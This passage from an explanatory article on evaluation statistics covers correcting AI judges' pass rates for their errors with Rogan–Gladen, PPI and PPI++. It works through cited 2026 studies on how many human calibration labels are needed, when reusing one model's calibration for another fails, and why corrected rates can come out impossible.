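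1. Draw a random sample of the model's answers and get reference verdicts for them. Suppose people pass 68% of 200 answers.
2. Have the judge grade the same 200 answers. Suppose it passes 70%.
3. Have the judge grade the remaining answers. Suppose it passes 72% of another 1,000.
4. Multiply the difference between the judge's two rates by a weight, *λ*, and add the result to the human rate.

The judge passed two percentage points more of the remaining answers, which suggests that the human-labelled sample was slightly worse than the rest. The original version of PPI sets *λ* to 1 and so estimates an accuracy of 70%. PPI++ chooses the weight that minimises the variance. For two verdicts, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the best weight is:

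*λ* = *n* / (*n* + *m*) × *θ*(1 − *θ*)(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

In this formula, *m* is the number of human-labelled answers and *n* is the number graded only by the judge. With grader A as the judge, *λ* is about 0.52, and the estimate is 69%.

If a judge is little better than chance, *λ* is close to zero and PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human verdicts. With such a judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by a number close to zero, so its estimate is very uncertain.

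The table shows the margins of error, in percentage points, for 200 randomly chosen human labels, 1,000 further answers and a true accuracy of 70%.

| Method | With grader A | With grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | ±6.4 | ±6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.4 | ±8.2 |
| PPI | ±6.2 | ±6.1 |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 | ±5.0 |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that, with two verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be. In their simulations, the gap was largest for weak judges. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

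They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes for each pair of models (about 40 to 50) as calibration labels. The 90% intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are almost useless, since the rate can only lie between 0 and 1.

The gain from PPI++ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

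equivalent labels = *m* / (1 − *r*²(1 − *m*/*N*))

Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, and *N* is the total number of answers. For grader A, *r*² is 0.375, so 200 labels are equivalent to about 291. Arawjo recommends an *r*² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with an *r*² below 0.2 not worth using.

Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, with an absolute minimum of 15. These minimums keep the method reasonably dependable but not precise. With grader A and 30 labels, the margin of error would still be about 13 points. The evaluator shouldn't adjust the judge's prompt using the calibration answers, because the judge would then make fewer errors on those answers than on the rest.

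*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, when labels are scarce, the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates should be estimated together, with the error rates kept within plausible limits. For example, if a judge passes 18 of 20 correct answers, the estimate of its sensitivity must stay between about 0.78 and 0.94. The limits can introduce some bias but reduce the variance. The method's average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that use one pair of error rates for all answers. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence had an average squared error up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative.

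### Which assumption is safer?

PPI++ requires a random sample of the answers being assessed. Rogan–Gladen can use labels from other answers, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This difference matters because evaluators often fill calibration sets with incorrect answers to learn how the grader handles them, so those sets are not random samples.

Suppose half the calibration answers are correct, but a new model gets 90% right. Grader A would pass 60% of the calibration answers and 84% of the new model's. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 90%. PPI gives 74%, because it subtracts the ten points by which Grader A overstates accuracy on the calibration set. PPI++ gives about 65%. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of bias in simulations, so they prefer Rogan–Gladen.

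Their argument is sound if the judge's error rates are constant. But a judge may find one model's mistakes harder to spot than another's, or reject correct answers because of their style. An evaluator who can label a random sample of each model's answers should therefore usually choose PPI++, which doesn't assume constant error rates.

### Reusing a calibration set for another AI model

Labelling one model's answers and reusing the judge's error rates for other models saves a lot of work. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

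Fiedler used a third of the questions as the calibration set. For the shared calibration, he estimated each judge's sensitivity and specificity on Qwen's answers and applied those estimates to both models, as a company might do when comparing a new model with one it already uses. For PPI++, he used the same total number of labels, split between the two models.

The next table includes Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, for each combination of judge and model. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers at the same rate. The differences are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

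| Subject | Judge | *J* for Gemma | *J* for Qwen | True difference | Reported | Shared calibration | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 | 0.642 | 0.671 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.181 | 0.528 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
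| Law | Mistral Large | 0.142 | 0.184 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law | Gemma 4 | 0.393 | 0.486 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.342 | 0.446 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 | 0.366 | 0.428 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the correction based on Mistral Large's verdicts put Gemma 33 points behind. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, which excludes the actual difference.

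Mistral Large, the judge, passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The shared calibration used a pass rate of nearly 100% for Gemma's correct answers too, so the ones that the judge rejected made Gemma's estimated accuracy too low.

The low value of *J* then magnified the mistake. *J* is the gap between the judge's pass rates for correct and incorrect answers, so the reported rate rises by *J* as true accuracy goes from 0% to 100%. The correction divides by *J*, and the shared calibration used Qwen's value of 0.382 for both models. A one-point error in the reported rate therefore became an error of about 2.6 points in the corrected accuracy. With grader A's *J* of 0.60, it would become an error of 1.7 points.

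Fiedler derives the error from using Qwen's calibration for Gemma:

error = [accuracy of Gemma × sensitivity gap − (1 − accuracy of Gemma) × specificity gap] / *J* for Qwen

Each gap is the value for Gemma minus the value for Qwen. In biology, Mistral Large's gaps were −0.242 for sensitivity and −0.047 for specificity, and Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%. The formula predicts an estimate of about 31%, which is about 46 points too low. The actual estimate was lower, at 24%, probably because the calibration set was small.

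When two models share a calibration, the corrected difference between them is the reported difference divided by *J*. As long as *J* is positive, the correction cannot change which model is ahead. In biology, Qwen was already ahead in the raw verdicts, and the shared calibration made this wrong result look much stronger.

Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the estimates almost uninformative. For Mistral Large in biology, the correction divides by Gemma's own *J* of 0.094, which turns a one-point error in the reported rate into an error of nearly 11 points. The estimated difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to +53. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated a lead of nearly 15 points, about three times the true lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. In the other three subjects, PPI++ was generally the most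 dependable method.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference in *J* between the two, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against shared calibration, but a small one isn't enough to justify it. In the maths results, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the corrected comparison still favoured Qwen with high confidence when the models were practically tied.

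A judge can also have the same *J* for two models but different error rates. For example, its sensitivity may be 0.1 higher for one model and its specificity 0.1 lower. If *J* is 0.6, using one model's calibration for the other would then shift the corrected accuracy by about 17 points. Evaluators therefore need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

The reported difference between two models can be close to correct even when both accuracy figures are badly wrong. In law, Mistral Large's verdicts gave the models accuracies of 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. Both figures were too high by nearly the same amount, so the difference between them was almost exactly right.

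The task may have made the judges look worse than they would on ordinary factual answers. They had to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the answer key recorded only whether the final choice was right. A judge that rejected a correct answer because its reasoning was flawed was therefore counted as wrong, even though it had followed its instructions. The experiment also used only two fairly small models, so it shows that shared calibration can fail badly but doesn't establish how often that happens.

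Separate calibration can correct a ranking if there are enough labels. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred them on Chatbot Arena, using 100 random splits of the votes. With 10% of the votes as calibration labels, the correction raised the share of perfectly recovered rankings from 0% to 37% when Gemini 3 Flash was the grader and from 7% to 40% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was, but lowered it from 86% to 46% for GPT-4.1. With 40% of the votes as labels, the correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%.

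An accuracy rate still needs correcting when the judge agrees closely with people, because agreement scores such as kappa don't show which way the judge errs. In simulations by Arawjo, a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 on a two-verdict scale could cause a test to find a false difference between equally good groups about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### When the correction breaks down

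The Rogan–Gladen formula can return an accuracy above 100% or a failure rate below zero. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often AI models recommended items missing from a catalogue, using a model judge to check each item. For films, the correction pushed the rates for three of the four models below zero.

Ravikumar attributes this to the calibration set containing only three films that were missing from the catalogue. The judge's false alarm rate probably mattered too. The published figures imply that the judge made one mistake on the 43 labelled films, when it rejected a film that was in the catalogue. One mistake on the 40 films in the catalogue gives an estimated false alarm rate of about 2.5%. Three of the models had reported rates of only 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%, so subtracting the expected false alarms gave negative numbers.

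A corrected accuracy rate can come out below 0% or above 100%. This means that the calibration set was too small, the grader's error rates have changed, or both. Software usually replaces these impossible values with 0% or 100%, which hides the problem, so evaluators should also report the original value.

If a judge reports no failures, the formula has no failure rate to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that took food and drink orders. The automatic pass/fail check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. On a larger set, the model judge had often described problems in its notes, but the check didn't use those notes.

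Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate of zero gives no information about the true failure rate without independent human data. That is right for this check, which may have been unable to catch such defects at all. If earlier human labels had shown that a check caught 20% of faulty conversations, and it then flagged none of 100 conversations, that would rule out a failure rate above about 15%, but this bound would depend on the labels as well as the zero.

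Zhang and colleagues give an example of a check that does report some failures. If it catches 18% to 22% of real failures and reports a failure rate of 10%, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on how often it raises false alarms. The range is wide because they had not measured the false alarm rate.

### Comparing two corrected rates

Corrected rates from two evaluators are comparable only if the evaluators define the reference verdict the same way and draw their questions from the same population. A correction estimates the accuracy rate the reference graders would have reported if they had judged every answer, so it also reflects any mistakes or disputed verdicts of theirs.

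For the general accuracy ratings in the EBU and BBC study, a perfect correction for the grader's errors would give an accuracy of about 83% if only significant issues counted as inaccuracies, but about 52% if minor issues counted too.

Correcting for the graders' errors also doesn't make scores on different sets of questions comparable, such as a score on obscure facts and a score on the day's news.
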